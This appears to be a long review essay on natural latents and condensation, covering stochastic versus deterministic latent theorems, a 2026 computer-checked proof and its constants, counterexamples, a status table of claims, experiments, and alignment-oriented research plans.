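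Even this case took a lot of work. The formula for the best stochastic latent found involves a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. Gillen and Harwood showed only that small changes wouldn't improve this latent, so a substantially different one could still be better.

The plan for extending the result was to show that the stochastic error can never be much smaller than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁), so that a copy or a constant would always be good enough. A reader found a counterexample. Suppose each observable is a string of 2k random bits, of which the first k are the same in both strings and the rest are unrelated. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities equal k. A general proof would need a way to find structure that neither a copy nor a constant captures.

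Another attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of its components' errors. Gillen and Harwood needed an inequality in the opposite direction, to show that the mixture's error can't be far below that average. The versions they derived became useless in the limiting cases.

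They still thought the conjecture was true. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

### The proof of August 2026

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof written with the help of large language models. He had spent about a month experimenting with ways to use them. The proof was checked in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step.

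The theorem in Lorell's *Redux* states that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function f(X₁,X₂) such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|f) + H(f|X₁) + H(f|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)].

The left-hand side is the total deterministic error of f, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ. The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables have. Lorell proved the inequality with C = 1771.

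This result is stronger than the theorem announced a year earlier because the same f works for every possible Λ, and because the proof doesn't require every combination of values to be possible. The result also uses KL divergence to measure error, so one can use it directly with Theorems 1 and 2.

Lorell considered the proof "not suitable for even impolite human company" and didn't write it out in prose. He also hadn't carefully studied how it worked. When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he had no idea. The reader suggested that either some intermediate theory is missing or the conjecture isn't quite the natural one. Lorell hoped a simpler proof would help explain the difficulty.

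A proof in Lean can still go wrong if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. One reader had translated the conjecture into Lean by hand before Lorell's post appeared. He later used Lorell's files to prove his own version too, and that proof passed a second checker designed to resist deliberate cheating.

Readers quickly reduced the constant. One used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to lower it to 698, and a later contribution reduced it to 96. Lorell had estimated from numerical tests that the best possible constant was about 1.838, but another reader found that it is at least 1.948. It is therefore between 1.948 and 96.

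The size of C matters in practice. The exact bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit for two batches of 1,000 flips. With C = 96, the theorem allows a deterministic error of up to 96 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.88 bits. If C were 2, the bound would be about 2 bits, which would improve on the constant latent. The actual bound would do so only if some stochastic latent had a total error below 0.04 bits. So far, the result shows that the deterministic error must vanish when the stochastic error does, but it gives little information about moderately noisy systems.

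The proof also doesn't show how to construct f. One could try every way of grouping the combinations of values, but for all but the smallest tables there are too many groupings to check. Lorell said he still wanted a constructive proof.

One reader disliked the use of total errors. He wanted to keep the mediation error at its original level and bound only the redundancy errors, so that the latent would be guaranteed to explain the connection between the observables as well as before. Another reader's AI model, Claude Opus 5, found that this version is false.

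Its counterexample uses a fair coin toss and a written record that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals the toss with a probability of 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of the dependence between the toss and the record, and its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A constant leaves all of the dependence, so a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than this must vary with the toss or the record. Every such latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times more. Lowering the 1% probability toward zero raises this ratio without limit.

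The failure is narrow. It disappears if we allow a slightly larger mediation error, because the constant then qualifies. A stochastic latent can be informative on a random 1% of occasions, while a function of the observables can't, so requiring one error to match exactly is too strict. The same comment proposed weighting the mediation error differently in the total, which might yield a true generalization.

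With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a reader extended the result beyond two observables, proving in Lean that a similar bound holds for any number of them, though the constant grows with the number. His proof covers the whole range of redundancy conditions, from those where any single observable is enough to recover the latent to those where it takes all but one. He said he had used a lot of computing on a problem he didn't consider particularly important for the wider agenda.

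### The largest redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell had posted a second $500 bounty on 6 May 2025, for a stronger conjecture. They call a latent a "redund" if it satisfies the two stochastic redundancy conditions, whether or not it mediates. They conjectured that any two observables have a *maximal* redund, one that contains nearly all the information about the observables that any other redund contains. Under the conjecture, this maximal redund is also nearly a deterministic function of the observables, and its errors are at most a small multiple of those allowed for the other redunds. A proof with good enough bounds would also have settled the first conjecture and earned both bounties.

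In the exact case, the maximal redund is easy to find from a graph with a dot for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line between two dots if the values can occur together. An exact redund has the same value throughout each connected piece of this graph, so the maximal redund is the label of the piece. Information theorists have studied this quantity since the 1970s as Gács–Körner common information.

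The approximate version, as stated, is false. A reader outlined a counterexample that uses many independent copies of a noisy pair. Suppose X₁ lists a thousand coin tosses and X₂ lists a record of each toss, where each record has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Any single toss is a redund with an error of 0.011 bits, so a maximal redund has to contain nearly all the information in every toss. The errors add, so a list of all the tosses has an error of 11.4 bits. A different summary could reduce the error per toss but not eliminate it, because only a latent unrelated to a noisy toss and its record has no redundancy error. With enough tosses, the total exceeds any fixed multiple of 0.011 bits.

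The same reader suggested letting the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information, which seems reasonable, since 11.4 bits is a small part of a thousand bits. That version remains unproved. Lorell's 2026 theorem doesn't settle it, because the theorem is useful only when a single latent both mediates and is redundant, and the second conjecture also covers observables with no natural latent.

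### What depended on the lemma

The failure of the resampling lemma did little damage to published theorems. The main proof of August 2025 used the lemma, so it failed too. Wentworth and Lorell wrote the March 2025 draft of their paper before the lemma existed, and the draft's theorems concern stochastic latents directly. The September version appeared two weeks after the failed proof and more than a month before the flaw was found, but its theorems assume the deterministic condition from the start. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates both versions of Theorem 1 in terms of entropy and mutual information.

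The failed proof influenced which theorems they published. In August 2025 they announced plans to largely abandon stochastic latents and rewrite the paper around deterministic ones, because the new result made it safe to do so. The rewritten paper was correct, but from October 2025 until August 2026 nobody knew how many systems it left out.

The 2026 theorem fills much of this gap by showing that a system with a very good stochastic natural latent also has a good deterministic one, so Theorem 1 applies. The stochastic latent is a mediator, so it nearly determines the deterministic one. An agent whose concept is the exact bias of a coin therefore has the coarser concept that other agents are sure to share. The September theorems give no guarantee for the remaining digits of the bias, and the March draft gives one only under its independence assumption.

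## How much of the older mathematics survives in the new?

One equation has outlasted every change of definition since 2020. It states that some function of one part of the world always equals some function of another part:

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

This is the deterministic constraint that links neighbouring layers in the telephone theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell show that X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent, meaning one with all errors equal to zero, if and only if they are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint. The latent is then the value of that constraint.

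1. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent. By redundancy, each observable determines it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), which is a constraint. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
2. Now suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent given the shared value f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and call that value Λ. Either observable determines it, and it mediates, so it is natural.

If X₁ and X₂ are unrelated, a constant will do as the constraint, and the latent is empty.

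### A theorem from 2020

Wentworth had proved a harder version of this in October 2020, in *A Correspondence Theorem*. He showed that the same condition determines when two variables have a smallest common explanation U*, which he later called a minimal latent.

1. X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and so does X₂. U* therefore has no connection with the pair beyond what X₁ alone supplies, or beyond what X₂ alone supplies.
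2. It follows that if x₁ and x₂ can occur together, both lead to the same forecast of U*.
3. Two values of X₂ that can occur with the same value of X₁ then lead to the same forecast of U*, and from this Wentworth shows that they lead to the same forecast of X₁. The values sort into separate blocks, and the label of the block is the constraint.

Step 1 is the move that Bob makes in Theorem 2, when he adopts X₁ or X₂ as his latent.

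The same post contains the zero-error versions of two more recent results. Wentworth pointed out that the argument works for any constraint g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂), even if X₁ and X₂ have other things in common. Every latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ must determine the value of that constraint, which is the zero-error case of Theorem 1. He also found that allowing noise in U* gained nothing, because one can always remove the noise and keep the block label. This is the zero-error case of the theorem that Lorell's *Redux* established in 2026.

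The later work added control of the errors. In 2020 Wentworth assumed that his theorem would extend to approximations "in the obvious way". The extension was fairly easy for deterministic latents, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* included it by 2024, but the extension for stochastic latents took until 2026.

The first definition of abstraction survives too, with the added condition that X₂ must also determine the summary. In 2020 the abstraction was the smallest summary of X₁ for predicting X₂, which is the forecast P(X₂|X₁). *A Correspondence Theorem* uses this forecast as an explicit formula for f₁. The forecast always mediates between X₁ and X₂, and X₁ always determines it, so it is an exact natural latent if X₂ determines it as well.

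### Same constraint, different job

Resampling relies on the constraint too. According to *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, the information that survives endless resampling in a system of two variables consists of the values of such constraints.

The formalisms differ in how much the constraint must account for. Resampling includes every constraint but doesn't require the variables to be independent given those constraints. A telephone summary must account for all the information a layer contains about the starting point, M₀, while a natural latent must account for all the information X₁ and X₂ contain about each other.

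These requirements can conflict even when the constraints are exact. Suppose the first clerk in a line records the toss wrongly 10% of the time and all the later clerks copy perfectly. The telephone summary is the record, and it mediates because the toss and any later record are independent given the first record. But someone who saw the toss would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the record, so the record is not a natural latent between the toss and a later record.

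Copied string shows a second kind of failure. The telephone summary of a layer is its average length, and each copy adds an error with standard deviation σ.

The tenth layer has 1,024 strings. Their average contains all the layer's information about the original, so it mediates between the original and the layer. But the average equals the original length plus noise of almost σ. Someone who knows the original exactly can't recover the average any more closely than that, so redundancy fails.

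The errors made after the tenth layer change the average by less than σ/32 in total, or about 0.03σ, so the tenth layer and any later one both give the average to that precision. But this time the average doesn't mediate between the two layers. Each string in the tenth layer has its own descendants, whose average length is a noisy measurement of that string, and the average of all 1,024 strings doesn't show which ones are long.

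We can calculate how much information the average misses. The 2ᵐ strings in the tenth layer that descend from a single string m rounds earlier form a family, and we can compare the average of one half of the family with that of the other. However late the later layer is, it retains at least m/2 bits about this difference. For each m there are 2¹⁰⁻ᵐ such families, and the differences are all independent of one another. Adding up the bits for m from 1 to 10 therefore gives at least 1,018 bits, almost one bit per string.

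The telephone theorem leaves these bits out because they are irrelevant to the original string. If the chain began at the tenth layer instead, the message would include them. A telephone summary therefore depends on where the chain starts, while a natural latent depends on which pair of observables is chosen.

### Finite distances

The telephone theorem also doesn't cover some natural latents, because they don't last forever. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case, timescale separation in a Markov chain, where over some number of steps T, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest loses the information about where it started. The lasting component is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later.

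Suppose a fly is in one of two rooms joined by a tiny gap, and is equally likely to start in either. Each second it moves to a random place in its room, with a one-in-a-million chance of going through the gap instead. After 1,000 seconds, the probability that it is in the room where it started is about 99.9%. Once we know the starting room, the fly's exact starting place gives no further information about its later position, so the starting room mediates perfectly between the two positions. The later position also leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the starting room. If we used a constant in place of the starting room, the mediation error would be 0.99 bits.

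After four months, the fly's position gives practically no information about where it started, so the telephone theorem's summary in the limit is empty. Natural latents avoid this problem because one can choose T, but some choices are bad. If T is about a day and a half, a latent that includes the starting room and one that leaves it out are equally poor, with an error of half a bit each. A good latent requires a wide gap between the information that fades quickly and the information that fades slowly. The line of careless clerks has no such gap, since every record loses information at the same rate.

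Resampling is a Markov chain, so the same reasoning applies to it. With 10,000 measurements of a stick, a hundred rounds of resampling replace every measurement error but barely change the average. A suitably rounded average is a fairly good natural latent between the system before resampling and the system after it. This recovers the useful part of the 2022 definition without an infinite limit. But this latent is between two states of an artificial process, and the same quantity need not be a natural latent between two parts of the original system.

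By 2023, Wentworth had another way to avoid the limit, which the reviewers sketched in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. It keeps a target, Y, as the telephone theorem does, but drops the chain of blankets. The method removes variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so if Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, at least one removal must lose no more than 0.01 bits. At that point, removing any single remaining variable would lose almost no information about Y, which is the weak form of redundancy from late 2023. Wentworth hoped to find interesting abstractions at these plateaus, but the argument doesn't guarantee any, because the plateau may come only after all the information about Y is gone.

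### A gas in every formalism

A gas in a closed box fits all the definitions, although each one divides it into different variables.

For the telephone theorem, the variables are snapshots of the whole gas, and the summary is its energy, molecule count and volume. Snapshots far apart in time are independent given these three numbers, and each snapshot determines them. The three numbers are therefore also a natural latent between the snapshots, and the gas is an example of timescale separation.

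For the exponential form, take a single moment and treat the velocities of the molecules as data about an unknown temperature T. In an ideal gas the velocities are independent given T, and their joint density is proportional to

exp[−(1/kT) · Σᵢ ½mvᵢ²],

where m is the mass of a molecule and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is the pattern that *Maxent and Abstractions* proposed for abstractions in general. The feature is a sum of local terms, the kinetic energies, and the multiplier, −1/kT, is the temperature in another form. The total kinetic energy is a one-number sufficient statistic for T. Since the molecules are interchangeable, the version of gKPD for identical samples in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* applies with no exceptions.

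Resampling gives nearly the same answer. Each round redraws the temperature given the velocities, then all the velocities given the new temperature. N molecules determine the temperature with a relative error of √(2/(3N)), and each round shifts it by about √(4/(3N)). In a litre of air, that shift is about seven parts in a trillion. Because the shifts are in random directions, it would take around two quintillion rounds to change the temperature by 1%.

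Wentworth and Lorell's observables are chunks of gas some distance apart in a fixed container, and only the temperature is uncertain. A cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 25 million molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within about 0.05°C. Two chunks of this size yield nearly the same temperature estimate, and chaos makes their other details approximately independent. If the density were also unknown, the latent would have to include it.

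Energy and temperature are almost interchangeable here, but they differ in whether they mediate between parts of a gas. If we know the exact total energy of an isolated gas in a box, we can work out the energy of the right half from the energy of the left half. The total energy therefore doesn't mediate between the two halves, even though it is a natural latent between snapshots. The temperature does mediate between them in the exponential description, where the total energy can fluctuate. For two tiny chunks of a large box, the difference between using energy and using temperature is negligible.

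The agreement is only weak evidence that the definitions capture the same idea in general. Wentworth had the gas in mind from the start. In his 2020 post, he pointed out that a few particles provide little information about temperature and pressure, while a large number are enough to determine both precisely. A gas at equilibrium also has only a handful of lasting quantities, and all other information about its earlier state is lost. The definitions are most likely to agree under these conditions.

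### One global ontology

In 2021, Wentworth combined the telephone theorem with *A Correspondence Theorem* to conclude that, in a fairly strong sense, all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one global ontology, or set of concepts. To the extent that an agent relies on natural abstractions, its own concepts would be estimates of some subset of that ontology.

For a single pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, and no errors, all the constraints between them combine into a largest one, which every latent that mediates between them must determine. Wentworth's example was the gravitational constant. If two sets of measurements always give the same value for it, any future theory that explains the agreement must contain something corresponding to that value.

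With more observables, different subsets can have different natural latents. Suppose drawers A and B contain copies of the same letter, and drawers B and C contain copies of the same photograph. The natural latent between A and B is the letter, and between B and C it is the photograph. No natural latent covers all three drawers, because no information can be read from every drawer, and a constant latent doesn't explain why the copies match. Someone who deals only with A and B needs only the letter. This fits Wentworth's picture of subsets, but the natural latents depend on which observables one compares.

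A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested listing each latent in the catalogue with the groups of variables that can determine it, preferably many small groups. Agents who see different but overlapping parts of the world could then look up the latents that all of them can recover. The reader also proposed adding the latents to the list of variables, so that higher-level concepts could be built from lower-level ones.

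The 2025 theorem replaces the part of the 2021 claim that alignment researchers most need, which is a guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's. It doesn't show that Bob's concepts come from a shared catalogue, because his latent may also contain a vast amount of other information. Small errors also add up when one combines many entries, so an approximate catalogue has no obvious largest version.

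The assumption about distributions has hardly changed. The 2020 theorem requires access to the true distribution of the observables, a requirement Wentworth wrote at the time that he would really like to get rid of. Theorem 2 instead requires Alice and Bob to have the same distribution, whether or not it is true. That is an improvement, but the broken channel example shows that its conclusion can fail when their distributions are only nearly the same.

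### Could maximum entropy return?

Natural latents have no counterpart to the exponential form. One suggestion for reconnecting the two uses local causal states, an idea from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Each point in a physical system has a past, which is everything that could have influenced it, and a future, which is everything it could influence. Two possible pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same forecast of the future. Replacing every point with its causal state produces a coarser description of the system.

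Shalizi conjectured that these states form a Markov field, in which each state is independent of the rest given its neighbours. If so, the Hammersley-Clifford theorem could be used to write their joint distribution as a product of local factors, the kind of distribution physicists derive from maximum entropy.

This alone would not rescue the old claim. The Hammersley-Clifford theorem can fail to apply when information is preserved exactly, as happened in Wentworth's argument from resampling. The conjecture is also about the distribution of the summaries, while Wentworth wanted a compact distribution for the low-level details given a summary. Finally, the local form does not limit the number of causal states, so the factors could still be too large to store.

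A causal state is also closer to a telephone summary than to a natural latent. It is a forecast, so the past determines it and it mediates between past and future, but the future may not determine it. A causal state is a natural latent when an observer can also recover it from the future.

### The main claims and their status

The years are those in which Wentworth or Lorell first put each claim forward in roughly this form.

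| Claim | Year | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any latent that mediates determines every exact constraint | 2020 | In use | Zero-error case of Theorem 1 |
| A small sufficient statistic forces a mostly exponential form (gKPD) | 2021 | Proved but set aside | No proof that abstractions meet its conditions |
| Forecasts from successive layers converge (telephone theorem) | 2021 | Proved but set aside | Covers only the infinite limit |
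| Summaries of distant information are small | 2021 | Withdrawn | No theorem limits their size |
| All natural abstractions fit into one global ontology | 2021 | Proved in part, set aside | Holds pair by pair, without errors |
| Interactions stay local given what survives resampling | 2022 | Refuted | The row of five clocks |
| Distant variables are independent given what survives resampling | 2022 | Repaired | A different argument works, for infinite systems |
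| Abstractions give exponential-family distributions | 2022 | Withdrawn | The proof failed, and the clocks are a counterexample |
| Minimal latents contain only what survives resampling | 2022 | Proved but set aside | Minimal latents often don't exist |
| Distant regions are independent given the starting state (lightcone theorem) | 2023 | Proved but set aside | The starting state keeps too much detail |
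| A deterministic natural latent is the smallest mediator and largest redundant latent | 2024 | In use | Holds with explicit errors |
| Alice can guarantee translation exactly when her latent is natural (Theorem 2) | 2025 | In use | Finite systems, but predictions must match |
| Redrawing a latent raises its errors at most ninefold | 2025 | Refuted, then repaired | Fails for KL divergence, holds for Jensen–Shannon |
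| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | 2025 | Repaired | Computer-checked proof in 2026 |
| An approximate maximal redund always exists | 2025 | Refuted | Errors add up over many noisy pairs |

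## Are natural latents being used, and what could replace them?

The theorems still in use concern distributions that someone has written down. In 2021 Wentworth also wanted to measure abstractions in simulations and trained networks, but he has published few measurements since then. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published the mediation and redundancy errors of a latent in real data or in a trained neural network.

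### What Wentworth and Lorell tried

The 2021 linear network of 50,000 variables is still the most detailed experiment. In the summer of 2022, Wentworth ran some simple checks on a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. Natural latents had not been defined yet, so he looked for information relevant at a distance. He thought the checks went well, but by a low standard. He later described the goal as being able to "move any stuff in any natural way at all" in the picture.

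In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell started on an image editor built around a standard image-generating network. It was meant to let a user change a natural latent inside the network and so change the picture in a way people find meaningful, such as moving one person's head. They chose the easiest and hackiest option at each step, hoping that even a failure would be informative. After three or four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake.

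Next, they spent several weeks of 2024 on fluid mechanics. People who simulate a fluid at several scales have to choose by hand which summary statistics to pass from the fine scale to the coarse one, and natural latents might automate that choice. The project looked promising because gases are the theory's best example, but they got no notable results. At the end of 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* doesn't report any results from it.

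Wentworth prefers image networks to language models because he cares about patterns in the physical world. Statistical links between parts of a photograph reflect actual humans and dogs much more directly than links between the words "human" and "dog" do. Several interpretability researchers disagreed, arguing that text is cleaner and richer in meaning, and that general facts about how networks learn should hold in either domain.

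In 2023, when reviewers complained about the lack of experiments, he answered that for the details he was still working out, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that the definitions give every error in bits.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Engineers can graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks, and Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on similar internal representations. This supports the hypothesis the theorems are meant to explain. But nobody has checked whether the shared representations mediate between anything, and networks might resemble each other simply because engineers build and train them in similar ways.

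### Searching for triples

The easiest way to look for natural latents, proposed in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, is to find three measured variables, A, B and C, each of which mediates between the other two. Three numbers then have to be small:

I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A).

If C is the latent, the first number is its mediation error and the other two are its stochastic redundancy errors. A variable already in the data serves as the latent, so nobody has to invent one.

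For example, suppose three clerks independently record the same fair coin toss. If each is wrong 10% of the time, each of the three numbers is about 0.09 bits, for a total of 0.27. This is only slightly better than a constant latent, which has a total error of 0.32 bits for any two of the records. If each clerk is wrong only 1% of the time, the total is 0.12 bits, compared with 0.86 for the constant.

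Once they have a good triple, Wentworth and Lorell would compute the deterministic constraint between its members, though Lorell's 2026 proof doesn't show how to do this. For the more careful clerks, a copy of any one record works, with a total error of 0.14 bits.

The number of triples is manageable, about 166 million for 1,000 variables. A bigger problem is that single variables are rarely good latents, so one may have to group them into batches first, as with the rolls of a loaded die. Someone then has to choose the batches, and estimating conditional mutual information between large groups of variables takes a lot of data.

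### Maximizing one sum

Another proposal replaces the two conditions with a single quantity to maximize. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* considers latents Λ that are functions of the observables X₁, …, Xₙ and have a fixed entropy of k bits, and maximizes the sum M = I(X₁;Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;Λ) over them.

1. Each redundancy error is H(Λ|Xᵢ) = k − I(Xᵢ;Λ), so together they come to nk − M.
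2. The mediation error is the sum of the H(Xᵢ|Λ) minus H(X|Λ), where X stands for all the observables together. Since Λ is a function of X, H(X|Λ) = H(X) − k. The mediation error is therefore C + k − M, where C is the mediation error of a constant latent.
3. Every extra bit of M lowers both errors by one bit.

Among latents of the same size, then, the best is the one with the largest M. The only trade-off is in choosing the size, as it was when Alice rounded the bias of Carol's coin. For two of the careful clerks, a copy of the first record has k = 1 and M = 1.86, so the formulas give a mediation error of zero and redundancy errors totalling 0.14 bits.

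The post also claims that an approximate natural latent exists if and only if the largest redundant latent is nearly as big as the smallest mediator. This is false if both latents must meet their conditions exactly. Suppose a record of a coin toss is wrong one time in a thousand. Every combination of toss and record is possible, so the only exactly redundant latent is a constant, with zero bits, while an exact mediator needs at least 0.99 bits. Yet a copy of the toss is an approximate natural latent, with an error of only 0.011 bits.

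The sum is probably easier to optimize than the two original conditions, but the search space is still enormous. Ten binary observables have 1,024 joint states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort those states into two labelled groups. The post doesn't try the method on data.

### Where the authors are looking now

*The Plan − 2023 Version* describes the route Wentworth hoped to follow. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. Natural latents belong to this step. Researchers would then look among those concepts for a good alignment target and "retarget the search", which Shallow Review explains as finding the part of the AI that works like a utility function and replacing it with the user's values.

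Natural latents were the main subject of Wentworth and Lorell's work in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 their main focus moved to finding the next starting point for progress, although Lorell returned to the old conjecture in 2026 and proved it.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* divides the remaining work into two "prongs". In the territory-first prong, which produced natural latents, researchers start from physical systems and ask which summaries suit them. In the mind-first prong, they would train several kinds of network on images or video of the real world and look for laws that govern how patterns in the data end up inside the networks. Ideally, they could learn how a network stores a pattern without first knowing which patterns exist, and then use the network to discover them. Wentworth and Lorell understand this prong less well and are working on it "pretty actively". They expect to need singular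 learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its errors, but none of their tools yet addresses the central problem.

On the territory side, natural latents can sometimes divide a large summary into parts. For instance, one can separate the wires and transistors of a circuit by looking for components of the summary that are natural over different physical pieces. But natural latents don't supply laws. They might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables that matter for a gas without giving the equation that relates them.

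Wentworth and Lorell also want to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. A reader suggested that people use this format because they can follow only a few interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. If the reader is right, the format is evidence about human minds more than about the world. Another reader doubted the last step of the plan, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work and may not be natural for an AI.

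As a different starting point, Wentworth has suggested in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* that natural concepts may mainly be the rare functions whose outputs stay predictable when a few inputs are unknown. Most functions become unpredictable in that case. The post opens with the chaotic gas, in which only conserved quantities stay predictable. If the suggestion is right, it would be useful to characterize all the functions that stay predictable. Wentworth recalled one narrow result, that the least sensitive functions with yes-or-no outputs are weighted votes.

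Coin tosses can illustrate his idea. If ten of 101 fair tosses are hidden, someone who sees the rest can still guess which side came up more often and be right about 90% of the time. But if even one toss is hidden, they have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the number of heads is odd or even.

Wentworth has not yet defined insensitivity, and readers argued over this second kind of function. A row of bits could change over time in a way that always preserves whether the number of ones is odd or even. This parity is conserved, like energy in a gas, and can be a natural latent between the whole row at one time and at another. But it is extremely sensitive to any unknown bit, so no small part of the row reveals it. The idea is a direction for research and cannot yet replace the theorems.

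### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, published in 2025, is the strongest candidate to succeed natural latents. Both aim to find conditions under which different minds must use the same latents. Condensation also allows for many latents at once and records which observables each one concerns.

In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The only aim is to minimize the text the clerk has to fetch. If each visitor asked only one question, the best system would be a separate notebook for each answer. Because visitors may ask several, it is better to put whatever two answers have in common into its own notebook, so that the clerk never fetches the same information twice. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski compares the tags to a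 library's card catalogue.

Formally, there may be a latent Λ_S for every non-empty set S of observables, though most are usually empty. The latents whose sets include Xᵢ must together be enough to reconstruct Xᵢ. For any set of observables Q that someone asks about, the score is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all Λ_T with T larger than S and containing it),

where the sum runs over every S that overlaps Q. The broader latents appear in the condition because the clerk always fetches them too, so the narrower notebooks need not repeat them. The score can never be lower than H(X_Q), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every Q.

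The three drawers from earlier, where A and B share a letter and B and C share a photograph, show how this differs from a natural latent. Suppose the letter is one of eight equally likely letters (3 bits) and the photograph is independently one of 32 equally likely photographs (5 bits). The table compares three filing systems.

| Drawers asked about | Information in them | Each drawer filed separately | Everything in one latent | Letter under {A, B}, photograph under {B, C} |
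|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 5 bits | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| A and B | 8 bits | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| B and C | 8 bits | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| All three | 8 bits | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The last system is perfect, but no single latent does well across all three drawers. A constant has a mediation error of 8 bits. A latent containing both items mediates exactly, but drawer A leaves 5 bits of it unknown and drawer C leaves 3. The letter alone and the photograph alone each have a total error of 8 bits as well.

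Natural latents and condensation agree when all the observables share the same information. In an example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a coin toss picks the topic, either animals (cat or dog) or tools (hammer or saw), and three words are then drawn independently from that topic's pair. The topic is an exact natural latent because any one word reveals it and the words are otherwise unrelated. The perfect condensation files the topic under all three words. It also files one bit under each word to identify it, and natural latents leave these bits out.

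### When two condensations must agree

A condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Each observable in S determines Λ_S by itself.
- The latents depend on one another only through broader latents, those that cover every observable the narrower one covers and more.

These are redundancy and mediation again, applied at every level. Eisenstat's main theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any set S, Λ_S and all the broader latents in each condensation are together a function of the corresponding latents in the other.

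The theorem has to use bundles because models can divide information differently between levels. In one model, the latent for word 1 might be "first of the topic's two words", and in another it might be the whole word, "cat". Both models score perfectly, since "cat" adds only one bit once the topic is known. The first latent determines the second only when combined with the topic.

In the perfect case, the result follows from applying Theorem 1 repeatedly, which showed that any mediator determines any redundant latent. We call the two models' latents Λ and Γ.

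1. The Γ latents tagged with 1 reconstruct X₁, and those tagged with 2 reconstruct X₂. By the second condition, these two groups are independent given the latents they have in common. Those common latents therefore mediate between X₁ and X₂.
2. X₁ alone determines every Λ latent tagged with both 1 and 2, and so does X₂. These latents are redundant.
3. By Theorem 1, the Γ latents shared by 1 and 2 determine the Λ latents shared by 1 and 2.
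4. For concepts shared by 1, 2 and 3, repeat the argument with the common latents from step 1 in place of X₁, and X₃ in place of X₂. Continue in this way for larger sets.
5. Exchange the roles of the two models.

Condensation therefore generalizes the existing theorems but doesn't make them unnecessary. Each application needs redundancy from one model and mediation from the other, as with Alice and Bob.

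Researchers have also worked out how to convert between natural latents and condensations. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with at most twice the error if the latent is filed under all the observables and each observable under itself. In the other direction, for any group of observables, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a natural latent of the weak kind from 2023, which can be recovered after dropping any one observable. In the drawers example, this natural latent consists of the letter and the photograph, which any two drawers reveal. It meets the current, stronger condition when nothing is shared by only part of the group.

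If condensation succeeds, natural latents may last as its simplest case, in which anything shared by some of the observables is shared by all of them. Condensation would also make precise the catalogue of concepts that Wentworth hoped for in 2021, with each concept listed under the observables that reveal it.

### Concepts that no single observation reveals

Condensation shares several weaknesses with natural latents. Someone still has to choose the observables. Demski also points out that the score measures only the effort of retrieving information, not of using it, so a notebook written in an unbreakable code scores as well as a readable one.

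A perfect condensation may also not exist, even approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses and X₃ records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so they share no information that could be recovered from either one alone. Each variable therefore has to be stored separately, which takes 3 bits even though the three together contain only 2.

More often, one observation reveals too little about the latent. Eisenstat addresses this in *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) with "almost perfect condensation", which requires that a latent be recoverable from any sufficiently large group of the observables it concerns. In his example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice from a bag of dice with unknown biases. One sum reveals little about a die's bias, but it can be estimated from many sums that involve that die. Wentworth and Lorell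 handle this problem by grouping rolls into batches before the analysis. Eisenstat's definition includes the grouping, which seems to be an advantage when different concepts need different groups.

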